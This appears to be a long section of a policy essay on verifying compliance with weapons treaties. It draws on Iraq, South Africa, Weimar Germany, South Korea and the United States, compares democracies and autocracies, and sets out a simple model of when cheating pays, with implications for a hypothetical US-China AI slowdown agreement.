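A government that hides its violations well may find it hard to show that it has stopped them. Iraq destroyed its germ weapons in 1991. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, after claiming publicly that Iraq had an active germ-weapons programme. The invaders captured many of the government's records, including tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, so historians can compare what he told inspectors with what he said in private.

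### A small programme that the bombers missed

Iraq's intelligence service began working on germ weapons in the early 1970s, under cover of an institute that posed as an academic body. The government closed the institute in 1979 after finding fraud and little progress, according to *Biological Warfare* (2004) by the Iraq Survey Group, the team of weapons experts that searched Iraq after the invasion. A second attempt began in 1983, and Rihab Taha, a microbiologist who had recently earned her doctorate in Britain, soon led the research. Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on the programme, less than a hundredth of the number who worked on the Soviet one.

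Iraq's biological weapons programme got much of what it needed from ordinary suppliers. A British company sold Iraq's health ministry 40 tons of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, which went to Taha's group. She ordered anthrax strains from an American collection by pretending they were for work at Baghdad University. In 1988 the programme opened its own production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert south of Baghdad.

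After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, rushed biological agents into production. By mid-January 1991 Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a mould poison that can take decades to cause cancer. Saddam named Israeli and Saudi cities and American forces as targets but never gave the final order to use the weapons. They were crude, and Smithson thinks most would have killed the germs on impact or spread them badly.

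The CIA knew before the war that Iraq possessed filled germ weapons, but not where they were. Analysts looked for buildings with several fences, guard towers and heavy ventilation. They missed Al Hakam and a vaccine plant at Al Daura, which was making botulinum toxin without much visible security. They also wrongly identified two other sites as producers. Coalition aircraft destroyed an infant formula factory that had no part in the programme, and hit 19 storage bunkers but none of the places that held the filled weapons.

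### Making a false statement true

Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, so its clearest breach came after the Gulf War. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, gave it 15 days to declare them, and tied the lifting of economic sanctions to its disarmament. The IAEA would check the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would check everything else. On 18 April Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote to the UN that Iraq had no biological weapons programme.

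Saddam then let Kamel destroy the weapons in secret. Taha's staff neutralised the germs with chemicals, blew up the bombs and scrubbed the drains at Al Hakam. They burned, buried or hid most of the documents. Taha also made the scientists sign a paper threatening them with execution if they told inspectors about the work. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on Iraq's response to foreign pressure, quotes a 2004 CIA review, according to which Iraq did this to make its false declarations "correct in a legalistic sense".

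Saddam expected the inspections to be short and wanted to be able to restart the germ weapons programme afterwards, so he kept Al Hakam and its scientists together by pretending that the plant made protein for animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. It could produce only kilograms of protein, while officials put the country's needs at 70 tonnes a year, so Iraq enlarged the plant to make the story more believable. The plant did make the pesticide, about 40 tons a year, but farmers disliked it because the powder was too fine and blew away. Powder that fine is well suited to a germ weapon. A former anthrax technician later told the Iraq Survey Group that the production line could have switched to anthrax in a week.

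Iraq had given up its weapons but was still violating the resolution, because it had hidden the factory and lied about the past. It had destroyed the weapons in secret, which left it without the best evidence that it had disarmed.

### Inspectors, then a defector

Some UNSCOM inspectors realised during their first biological inspection, in 1991, that the Iraqis were lying, but proving it took nearly four more years. Early in 1995 the inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more growth media than its small civilian industry could use. In May, Aziz advised Saddam to admit to a past programme, because France and Russia could not argue for lifting sanctions while such an obvious gap in Iraq's account remained. Kamel also favoured some admissions but wanted to stay silent about the filled weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but still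 denied putting them into weapons.

Kamel fled to Jordan on 7 August and was soon talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraq then admitted to the bombs and warheads and withdrew the declaration it had completed three days before he left. To put the blame for the concealment on Kamel, officials locked boxes of weapons records in a henhouse on his chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and the regime killed him. In June the UN supervised the destruction of Al Hakam.

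The inspectors forced Iraq to admit production five weeks before Kamel left, and he then exposed the weapons that Iraq was still denying. Dick Cheney, the American vice president, later said the affair showed that defections often reveal more than inspections, though the dates only partly support him. Iraq's concealment had lasted four years and three months, less than a third as long as that of the Soviet programme, which was not inspected. But UNSCOM had powers that few governments would accept from foreigners. Iraq had lost a war, and its economy depended on what the inspectors reported.

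### Why Saddam did not clear up the doubt

Iraq told more of the truth after August 1995, but other governments trusted it less. The CIA's review found that the new admissions "strengthened the West's perception of Iraq as a successful and efficient deceiver". Inspectors could not confirm the further declarations Iraq submitted in 1996 and 1997. To prove that it had blown up 157 bombs, for example, Iraq needed fragments, records or credible witnesses. But it had destroyed or hidden most of its records, and its witnesses had spent four years repeating cover stories.

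A common explanation after the invasion was that Saddam had deliberately kept the doubt alive to deter Iran, Israel and rebels at home. He certainly feared Iran, which gave him good reason not to reveal his weakness. The Iraq Survey Group found that all senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as the country's main enemy in the region, and that it was Saddam's strongest reason for wanting to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. But wanting weapons against Iran does not prove that he was bluffing about having them, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new evidence of a bluff in the captured records.

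The tapes show that Saddam wanted sanctions lifted and came to believe that honesty would not achieve it. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official policy. He told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes. His choice in those years is easier to explain by this despair than by a wish to deter Iran, although that wish may have made him less concerned about the remaining doubt over Iraq's weapons.

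At a meeting shortly before the air strikes, Saddam said he was afraid his own comrades might think Iraq still had hidden weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them. If he felt he had to reassure his inner circle, foreigners could hardly have known what to believe.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how each new admission made the lifting of sanctions less likely, because it proved that Iraq had lied before, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. By 2002 a new confession would have strengthened the case for war. Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting their own officials to cooperate with the inspectors, even as an invasion approached. Subordinates feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it. The enforcement power he had used to keep them quiet worked much less well when he needed them to talk. An official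 who had once signed a paper threatening him with death could not easily tell whether an order to be open was sincere.

Iraq was also still hiding things. The intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories, where it had tested poisons on prisoners in the mid-1990s. Scientists kept giving the UN a false account of how they had moved and destroyed the bulk germs, and one official kept seed stocks, which could be used to grow new cultures, until 2003. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that any of this belonged to a military programme, but an inspector who discovered any of it would reasonably have suspected a larger deception.

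### The assessments of 2002

By the autumn of 2002 inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years. An American intelligence estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's germ-weapons programme was active, and larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. The British government's dossier of September 2002 claimed that Iraq could produce germ agents within weeks and fire some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Smithson notes that the 45-minute claim came from a single uncorroborated source.

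Both governments also described mobile germ factories. The American version depended on one Iraqi defector, a chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He said that Iraq had built seven such units to evade inspectors and that three had started production, according to the Iraq Survey Group, which later judged his reliability "highly questionable". His story was attractive partly because it explained why nobody could find a factory. After Kamel's defection, Western analysts tended to assume that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so they saw an empty building as only weak evidence that Iraq had none. Unlike the programme Pasechnik had described, Curveball's did not exist. Defectors' claims need independent checking, which is difficult in a closed country.

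Inspectors returned in November 2002. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and offer people for interview. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, writes that the IAEA thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. He took part in the inspections and is not a neutral judge of their success, but later searches confirmed the result. The Americans and British still invaded in March 2003.

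Better proof of compliance might not have prevented the US invasion of Iraq. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023), a review of the scholarship, finds historians divided over whether Washington acted mainly for its own security or to preserve its dominance. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro argue that the main motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring the nuclear weapons it was suspected of seeking. *Sanctions with Inspectors* collects evidence that President George W. Bush had decided on war by mid-2002, regardless of what the inspectors might find. Doubt about Iraq's weapons was the public justification for the war, but it is less certain that this doubt caused it.

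### What the occupiers could not prove

The Iraq Survey Group could go wherever it wanted in an occupied country. Its first leader, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that it had found remnants of old programmes and a network of secret laboratories but no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. His successor, Charles Duelfer, told the US Senate a year later that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* (2004). The group found no sign that Iraq had a germ-weapons programme after 1996, or that Saddam was even interested in one. It concluded that two captured trailers, which American officials had suspected were mobile germ factories, almost certainly made hydrogen.

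Even so, the Iraq Survey Group could not account for everything. It judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the 157 bombs, and said that fragments of up to 25 more might remain undiscovered. Its account of how Iraq destroyed its chemical and germ agents relied heavily on one Iraqi scientist, Mahmud Bilal, a reliance the group called "a weakness in our analysis". Investigators with unlimited access, captured archives and prisoners to question could not account for everything, so Saddam could not have done so for the inspectors in 2002 with the evidence he had left.

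Koch and colleagues observe that the invasion settled whether Iraq had complied, but at an "enormous" cost. Other states bore part of that cost, even though Iraq had abandoned the forbidden programme years earlier.

### South Africa's disarmament

South Africa also built and destroyed weapons in secret, but it was much more successful at convincing other countries that it had destroyed them. Under apartheid it was only partly an autocracy, since white citizens could vote their government out while most of the population could not vote. In the 1980s it built a small nuclear arsenal, which it had dismantled by 1991. Kelley counts seven devices. *South Africa* (2023), an archive's summary of a document from the time, gives six, probably because the seventh was unfinished.

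South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, after destroying its nuclear weapons, and did not disclose that it had built them, which the treaty did not require. Waldo Stumpf, who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later explained that officials feared the kind of confrontational inspections then under way in Iraq. IAEA inspectors arrived in November to check the country's declared uranium and soon became suspicious. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and destroyed nuclear weapons, and he invited the IAEA to inspect.

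*Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes how IAEA staff began with a kind of audit, comparing old operating and accounting records with the kind and quantity of nuclear material they found. They needed access to closed plants and years of archives, which South Africa provided. After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added weapons specialists to the team and extended its task to the abandoned weapons programme (von Baeckmann et al., 1995). Inspectors could now visit every site that had been involved. The agency reported on the uranium in September 1992 and on the weapons programme in September 1993, just under two years after the check began.

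South Africa could not open all its records because many no longer existed. It told the IAEA that it had already destroyed the weapon components, drawings and computer software, so inspectors could check the uranium much better than the history of the weapons. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that governments should not destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it properly. He also warns that some people may refuse to accept even a successful disarmament. Most governments did accept South Africa's, and the country could keep large amounts of highly enriched uranium under ordinary inspection, whereas foreigners took such material out of Iraq.

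Candour aside, South Africa's disarmament was easier to verify than Iraq's. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the total with roughly how much a plant should have made according to its records. They can't do the same for germs, because a scientist can destroy a tonne of anthrax and grow more from a vial. Other governments could also see why South Africa wanted to disarm. It was changing its whole political system, whereas Saddam was still in power and still had the enemies for whom he had built his weapons. In 1994 the apartheid government's former opponents took over the state, including its archives and scientists, and they had no obvious reason to protect their predecessors' secrets.

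### Witnesses who are free to disagree

Hundreds of people in Iraq knew what had happened to the germ weapons, but their testimony was of little use to inspectors. A witness adds something to a government's own statement only if he could safely contradict it, and Saddam had made sure that nobody in Iraq could. In 1991 any scientist, honest or not, would have given inspectors the same answer, because he risked execution for giving any other. When the denials later became true, they sounded the same as before.

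Chinese engineers might be in a similar position under an AI slowdown agreement. If Beijing closed a secret project and its staff confirmed the closure, American officials would have to consider whether staff who said otherwise would have been punished. They might reasonably discount the testimony and conclude that the project was continuing. A government that wrongly believes its rival is cheating has the same reason to abandon the agreement as one that is right, so a false alarm could end the slowdown even if both sides were complying.

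A government that preserves physical evidence can use it to replace some of the missing testimony. Soviet officers destroyed their missiles in front of American inspectors, so the United States didn't have to rely on Moscow's word. Iraq could have blown up its bombs in front of UNSCOM in the summer of 1991, but Saddam would first have had to admit that they existed, and Aziz believed this would give the United States a pretext to attack. Saddam's enemies could also have used any list of sites he gave inspectors to choose bombing targets.

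## Do democracies keep weapons agreements better?

Autocracies committed most of the secret violations described so far, and Koch and colleagues blame autocratic government for this. If newspapers and parliaments do expose cheating, it should be rarer and end sooner in democracies. Yet Germany in the 1920s, South Korea and the United States all did secret work that broke a weapons agreement or came close to breaking one. Germany's violations were by far the largest of the three, and exposing them harmed the people who spoke out more than it harmed the programme.

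### Germany's secret rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles, which came into force in January 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men. It also banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines, chemical weapons and the general staff that had planned Germany's wars. Inspectors from the victorious powers could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. Germany was by then a parliamentary democracy, the Weimar Republic.

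The army began evading the treaty at once. Koch and colleagues describe how it re-created the general staff under the name Troops Office. From 1925, designers from the arms firm Krupp worked under a false name on a family of tanks, which the army called tractors. Shipyards in the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and elsewhere built submarines to German designs. Much of the other work took place in the Soviet Union, with which Germany had signed a treaty at Rapallo in 1922. The aircraft maker Junkers had a plant there, and Krupp made artillery shells there and shipped them to Germany. Almost a thousand German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret Soviet air base at Lipetsk.

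General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army until 1926, reportedly tried to keep the violations from the civilian government. But Gustav Stresemann, one of the republic's leading elected politicians, knew about many of them and approved. He was chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister for six years.

On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian published a report by its Berlin correspondent, Frederick Voigt, on munitions shipped from Russia and on the Junkers agreement. Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024) reproduces the historian Frank McDonough's account of the affair. A German daily reprinted Voigt's article and then ran a follow-up, *Die Sowjetgranaten* ("The Soviet Shells"), which notes that the Communist newspaper Rote Fahne called the report untrue. German Communists disliked the German army, but the story also embarrassed Moscow.

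Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former chancellor, took up the charges in the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 16 December. He disclosed the cooperation with the Soviet army and said that German commanders were illegally evading the limit of 100,000 men, according to Weimarer Republik's *The Weimar Republic*. He accused the war minister, Otto Gessler, of conniving while officers obtained money and war material from Russia, including gas bombs, according to The Spectator (1926). Deputies shouted "knave" and "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out, the Press Association's *German Politics* reported. The next day the Reichstag passed a vote of no confidence and the government resigned.

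The motion passed because the Nationalists unexpectedly sided with the Social Democrats, according to a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, though the two parties had opposite complaints. Time's *Christmas Crisis* explained that the Nationalists had supported Gessler in the past because they thought he was secretly preparing an army of revenge. They did not want to stop the rearmament, so the vote was not simply a parliament punishing a government for breaking a treaty. The Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926) reported that the chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, had declined to answer Scheidemann's speech, saying that it concerned past events. Within weeks Marx formed a new government that included the Nationalists, and Gessler kept his ministry.

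Scheidemann's own party suffered more from his speech. Weimarer Republik notes that it turned moderate politicians as well as the right against the Social Democrats, because the moderates also rejected the Versailles terms. The consequences were worse for Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly Die Weltbühne. The magazine printed an article about the army's hidden air force in 1929, and in 1931 Germany's supreme court sentenced him to eighteen months in prison for betraying military secrets. The court acted under a democratic constitution, two years before Hitler took power.

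Foreign governments did not act on the exposure either. Their inspectors had already reported in December 1924 that Germany was rebuilding its general staff and training extra volunteers. The Spectator remarked that British newspapers had been printing for months what Scheidemann told the Reichstag. The British and French still disbanded the inspection commissions early in 1927, weeks after his speech, and left the matter to the League of Nations, which did nothing. Koch and colleagues find that the Social Democrats' revelations had no discernible impact on the German government or the Allies. They also list the disguised tanks among the violations the Allies never discovered, so a free press and an opposition party had exposed only part of the programme.

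The Weimar Republic is a poor test of how an established democracy treats a promise it makes freely. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under duress after losing a war, and its army was strong enough to resist civilian control. The case does show that a free press protects an agreement only if enough people at home want the government to keep it. Most Germans thought the treaty unjust, so they regarded the person who revealed a violation as the offender. Americans might regard an engineer who exposed their country's secret breach of an AI slowdown the same way if voters saw the slowdown as a gift to China.

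### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without reporting it. They had made about 200 milligrams, some of it enriched to 77 per cent, near the level usual in weapons. The agency also found that South Korean scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982. South Korea's safeguards agreement under the NPT required it to declare both activities.

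A bomb needs kilograms of either material, so these experiments came nowhere near producing one. They still help compare governments, because South Korea's nuclear scientists did undeclared work under a military regime in 1982 and under an elected president in 2000. The government said that the scientists who enriched the uranium had acted out of curiosity and without permission. If so, the enrichment was a failure of enforcement power rather than a decision by an elected government to cheat, although the institute belonged to the state.

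South Korea's government reported the laser experiments itself, in the fuller declarations required by the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which the country had recently accepted. No journalist or defector exposed them. An autocracy could have accepted the same rules.

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the matter was of serious concern. In November 2004 the agency's board decided not to refer South Korea to the Security Council, since the quantities were small and there was no sign that the work had continued. The board did refer Iran in 2006. Iran had hidden a far larger programme for many years, so the different treatment was reasonable, though politics may also have contributed. *Enforcement* (2022), a book chapter on how states respond to NPT violations, argues that states always choose whether to punish a violator, and that they take its policy preferences into account.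 An American ally with an elected government can expect some leniency. Counting punishments would therefore make democracies look more law-abiding than they are.

### American research on germ weapons

On 4 September 2001, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects on biological weapons. The CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. To learn whether terrorists could build a germ factory from equipment anyone could buy, a Pentagon agency had built a small one in Nevada and used it to grow harmless bacteria. The Pentagon's intelligence agency planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically altered, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

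American officials said that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. The BWC's exception for defensive work covers germs but not weapons or delivery equipment designed for hostile use, so the bomblet was the hardest to justify. The government argued that a copy built to study a threat is not designed for hostile use. Critics replied that Washington would never have accepted this excuse from Moscow. Officials in the Clinton administration, which began the work, had disagreed about whether it was legal.

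The United States had not mentioned the projects in the yearly declarations that BWC members exchange, and in July 2001 the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. Other governments had to trust the American account of the projects' purpose. No international body ever ruled on whether the projects violated the treaty. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the article, and anthrax spores sent by post killed five Americans that autumn. Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence. The government did not prosecute the reporters for the story.

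The oldest of the American projects began in 1997, and newspapers revealed it after about four years, compared with more than fourteen for the Soviet programme. This comparison is somewhat too favourable to the United States, because it sets a handful of small projects against a network of weapons plants. But it supports the view that secrets leak faster from a country where officials can talk to reporters and reporters can publish.

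*Democracies Violating Commitments* (2016) accuses the United States more broadly of repeatedly breaking its promises and making treaties less meaningful. Its leading example is the American plan for nuclear weapons that could destroy underground bunkers, possibly in countries without nuclear weapons. That would have conflicted with an assurance the United States gave alongside the NPT but not in its text. However, the government made the plan public, and dropped it in 2005 after Congress refused to fund it. The plan hurt American credibility, but announcing it gave other countries time to object.

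### Cheating inside a treaty or refusing to join

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 without violating the NPT, because it had never joined. *Disaggregating Noncompliance* (Fuhrmann and Berejikian, 2012) distinguishes this kind of case, which it calls abstention, from predation, which is cheating as a member of the treaty. The study covers every country with an active nuclear weapons programme between 1968 and 2004. After controlling for other influences, including states' motives for wanting a bomb, Fuhrmann and Berejikian found that governments were less likely to cheat as members when other institutions could restrain the executive, but that elections had no such effect.

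This evidence, the most relevant statistical evidence on secret weapons programmes, suggests that political scientists should look beyond whether a leader can lose an election. Voters rarely know about a secret programme, but a legislature that controls money or a court that can demand documents is more likely to discover and stop one. A leader who expects this has reason not to sign a treaty he means to break.

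The result comes from a small sample of governments, because few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and the sample cannot include programmes that nobody has discovered. It also includes only governments that wanted the bomb, so the result cannot show whether constraints on leaders make them less likely to want one.

Democracies show similar caution in military alliances. In treaties signed between 1815 and 2003, allied democracies were more likely than other governments to promise only to consult each other in a crisis. When they did promise to defend each other, they more often limited the conditions under which they would have to fight. If democracies keep more of their promises, it may be partly because they make promises that are easier to keep.

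This kind of caution would be a bigger problem for an AI slowdown. The NPT could function without India, but an agreement between the United States and China would be worthless if either refused to join. An American president who doubted that he could keep the agreement might be honest and decline to sign it. China would then know not to expect American restraint, but AI development would continue at full speed.

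### Why compliance rates can mislead

Researchers who compare how often democracies and autocracies comply with agreements can usually study only governments that chose to join. This creates a selection problem, because a government's reasons for signing also affect whether it complies.

Suppose that 100 democracies and 100 autocracies are considering a treaty that bans a weapon, and that 20 governments in each group are determined to build it. All the autocracies sign. Among the democracies, 15 of the 20 that want the weapon expect their parliaments or newspapers to catch them, so they stay out. The invented figures would look like this:

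| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Governments building the weapon | 20 | 20 |
| Governments that sign | 85 | 100 |
| Signatories that cheat | 5 | 20 |
| Compliance among signatories | 94% | 80% |

The same number of governments in each group are building the weapon. In this example, democracy affects whether a government signs the agreement but not whether it arms. An analyst who looked only at the last row might wrongly conclude that democracy makes governments behave better.

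The last row still helps a foreign government judge how far to trust a signature. A democracy that signs voluntarily is more likely to comply than an autocracy that does, whatever the reason for the difference. It would be a mistake to expect the same of a democracy that signed under pressure. If other countries had pushed all 100 democracies into the treaty, the 15 that wanted to stay out would have cheated, and the compliance rate would have dropped to 80 per cent. Germany in the 1920s was such a reluctant signatory.

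Uneven detection distorts the figures in the other direction. If outsiders discovered all five cheats among the democracies but only half of those among the autocracies, the recorded rates would be 94 per cent for democracies and 90 per cent for autocracies, and most of the apparent difference would disappear. Nobody knows how large either distortion is for real weapons treaties.

Scholars have argued about the selection problem for two decades. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) concede to a critic, Jana von Stein, that it is a "very real problem", but they maintain that a treaty can both keep out unwilling governments and restrain the ones that join. The problem is severe for nuclear weapons because it is hard to tell countries that never wanted a bomb, and so had an easy reason to join the NPT, from countries that the treaty persuaded to give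 one up. Existing studies disagree about the treaty's effect, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether statistics can isolate it at all.

The example assumes that every autocracy signs, but does not explain why one that intends to cheat would do so. The obvious reason is to restrain its rivals while it continues its own weapons programme. In *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture*, Hollyer and Rosendorff propose a less obvious one. In their model, an autocrat signs the ban on torture and then deliberately breaks it to show his domestic opponents how far he is willing to go. This works only if the opponents can see the violation, so it is unlikely to explain why an autocracy would sign a weapons agreement and violate it secretly. But it does undermine the common assumption that governments mostly join agreements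 they intend to keep.

Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, examines 37 European agreements since 1918 that restricted rivals' conventional forces (non-nuclear weapons and troops). He judges about half of them successful and only a third complete failures, while many of the others became unnecessary when political relations improved. Koch and colleagues write that agreements nobody ever violated are rare, but this is compatible with Lippert's judgement because an agreement can achieve its purpose despite some cheating. Neither work compares the overall records of democracies and autocracies. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* tests great-power rivalry and three features of the agreements' design as possible causes of success in 22 cases, but not the form of government.

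### Do autocrats pay a price at home?

An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing out of a public commitment. Political scientists developed the idea to explain threats in military crises. A leader who threatens war and then retreats may look incompetent or unreliable, and voters can remove him. Because foreign governments know this, they should take his threats more seriously than those of a dictator who has no voters to fear.

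But many dictators have reason to fear removal by their own party or army. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the KGB, which he did not personally control. The Argentine military junta replaced three of its own presidents between 1976 and 1983. Members of a ruling party or officer corps can punish their leader if they can organise without his finding out and if their own careers will survive his fall. Under personalist rule, they usually cannot punish him. Saddam Hussein controlled the intelligence services himself and filled the top offices with relatives, who would have lost power with him.

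Military disputes between 1946 and 1999 fit this distinction. A target that believes a threat should be less likely to respond with military action. After controlling for military power, geography and alliances, the estimated chance of a military response was about 27 per cent when either a stable democracy or a single-party regime made the threat. It was about 37 per cent for military regimes, though the difference from democracies was too small to be statistically reliable, and 48 per cent for personalist rulers. For new democracies it was 44 per cent, perhaps because foreigners could not yet tell whether their institutions would work.

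These figures measure belief in threats, and applying them to treaty promises is risky. A leader makes a threat in public, and the people around him can see whether he carries it out. But those people may not know about a secret violation, or they may have approved it. The men who could have removed Brezhnev ran the country with him, and the Central Committee had endorsed the germ-weapons programme. Audience costs might deter a party leader from openly abandoning an AI slowdown that his colleagues valued, but they would do much less to stop him from cheating with his colleagues' approval.

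Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, studies treaties directly and reaches a similar conclusion about which autocracies are different. She compares how readily several types of autocracy sign international agreements and how well they comply. Autocracies ruled by a single dominant person through a political party, which she calls bossism, are more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to keep them. Other autocracies differ from democracies slightly or not at all. She suggests that earlier research found a democratic advantage because it put all autocracies into one group.

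Chyzh also finds that governments of every type are more willing to sign agreements with a boss, but less likely to comply with them afterwards. A partner's reputation may therefore affect whether a government complies. If an American administration came to regard Xi as a boss, it might feel freer to cheat on an agreement with him.

Her results concern international treaties in general, where violations are often visible, and may not hold for weapons that a government can hide. They are consistent with *Making It Personal*, an article in the American Journal of Political Science, which finds that personalist regimes are significantly more likely than any other kind to pursue nuclear weapons. Their rulers face few constraints and see a nuclear arsenal as protection against threats to their regime. A ruler's desire for a forbidden weapon matters at least as much as his respect for treaties,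 and on this evidence personalist rulers are worse partners in both respects.

### What votes and surveys can add

In 2025 Tobias Risse published what the Peace Research Center Prague describes as the first global statistical study of democracy and support for arms control. He used votes in the UN General Assembly from 1994 to 2016 and classified 1,178 resolutions by hand. More democratic states were more likely to support limits on conventional weapons, whoever proposed them. He found no overall link between democracy and support for limits on nuclear weapons. Democracies were more favourable to nuclear measures sponsored by other democracies and less favourable to those sponsored by non-democracies.

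General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so a government gives up very little by voting for one, and its vote is no evidence of whether it would comply. The nuclear result still matters for AI. If democracies distrust proposals about the most dangerous weapons because of who makes them, the US government might be less receptive to an AI slowdown if China proposed it, even if the terms were good.

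An experiment under way at Stockholm University may provide better evidence on compliance. *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, by Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, describes a survey of 2,000 senior officials in ten democratic and autocratic countries. Each official considers invented treaties that differ in subject, enforcement and how many other countries are complying, so the researchers can work out what affects the official's wish to comply. They expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more strongly, especially on social and political reforms. They expect a smaller gap on technical subjects and where most other autocracies are complying. The abstract reports no findings.

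Even clear results would need to be applied to secret weapons programmes with caution. Officials influence how a state carries out an ordinary treaty, but the Soviet foreign ministry's experience suggests that they may have no say over a secret programme and may not even know it exists.

### Which kind of autocracy is China?

Datasets that cover the twentieth century usually classify Communist China as a single-party regime. Its treaty record would then be close to a democracy's, based on Chyzh's evidence. The classification has become harder to defend since Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012. China abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, Xi began a third term as party leader in 2022, and he has removed many senior generals, including some he had promoted himself.

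Susan Shirk, an American scholar of Chinese politics, argued in 2018 that Xi had returned China to personalistic rule. If she is right, China now resembles Chyzh's bossism, the only kind of autocracy with a clearly worse record than democracies. Kerry Brown, a British scholar, disputes this and sees Xi's power as an expression of the Party's, used for the Party's purposes. If he is closer to the truth, Chyzh's results give little reason to trust China less than an elected government.

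However, party rule is a weak guarantee of compliance. The Soviet Union had a collective leadership when it approved the expansion of its germ-weapons programme in 1971. Single-party regimes can have a good average record across all kinds of treaties and still behave very badly on the few that matter most for security.

Fuhrmann and Berejikian's findings do not apply directly to China, which joined the NPT in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power. Their emphasis on constraints is still relevant, because any restraint on Xi would have to come from senior colleagues in the Party. Foreign governments can see how often he dismisses those colleagues, though they cannot observe their arguments with him.

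## When does cheating pay, and does a ruler's power change the sum?

A ruler considering a secret breach of a weapons agreement has to weigh what he would gain if other states never noticed against what he would lose if they did. His power at home affects both how much he could lose and how likely anyone is to notice.

### A simple model of cheating

Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 0 to the ruler. If he cheats, he gains G if nobody detects it and loses L if other states do, which happens with probability p. On average, cheating is then worth (1 − p) × G − p × L, which is more than 0 whenever p is below G/(G + L).

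If G is 10 and L is 5, the threshold is 10/15, or 0.67, so cheating pays unless the ruler expects other states to catch him at least two times in three. If a lighter punishment reduces L to 2, the threshold rises to 10/12, or 0.83. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured G or L for a real treaty.

The reasoning goes back to the early Cold War. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) used the same two factors, the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader, to judge how well short-notice inspections would deter cheating.

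Detection has to come early enough to matter, so p should be the probability that other states discover a violation before the ruler has what he wants. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering a secret project in any year. If the project needs five years to produce its benefit, the chance of discovery in that time is 67 per cent, just enough to deter a ruler whose G is 10 and L is 5. If it needs only one year, the chance is 20 per cent, which is far too low to deter him.

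### What a ruler's power changes

Enforcement power lowers p because a ruler can use it to silence people who might reveal the violation. It also lowers L. An elected leader whose government is caught cheating may face hearings, lawsuits and a lost election as well as foreign penalties. An autocrat may face only the foreign penalties, unless his own party or army can punish him. The table shows the two effects separately and together, again using illustrative numbers, with G at 10.

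| Situation | p | L | Average value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses can talk and the leader can lose office | 0.75 | 5 | −1.25 |
| Witnesses are silent | 0.50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| The leader faces no punishment at home | 0.75 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Witnesses are silent and there is no punishment at home | 0.50 | 2 | 4.0 |

Either change is enough to make cheating worthwhile. But the first row assumes that voters want the government to keep the agreement, and most Germans in the Weimar Republic did not.

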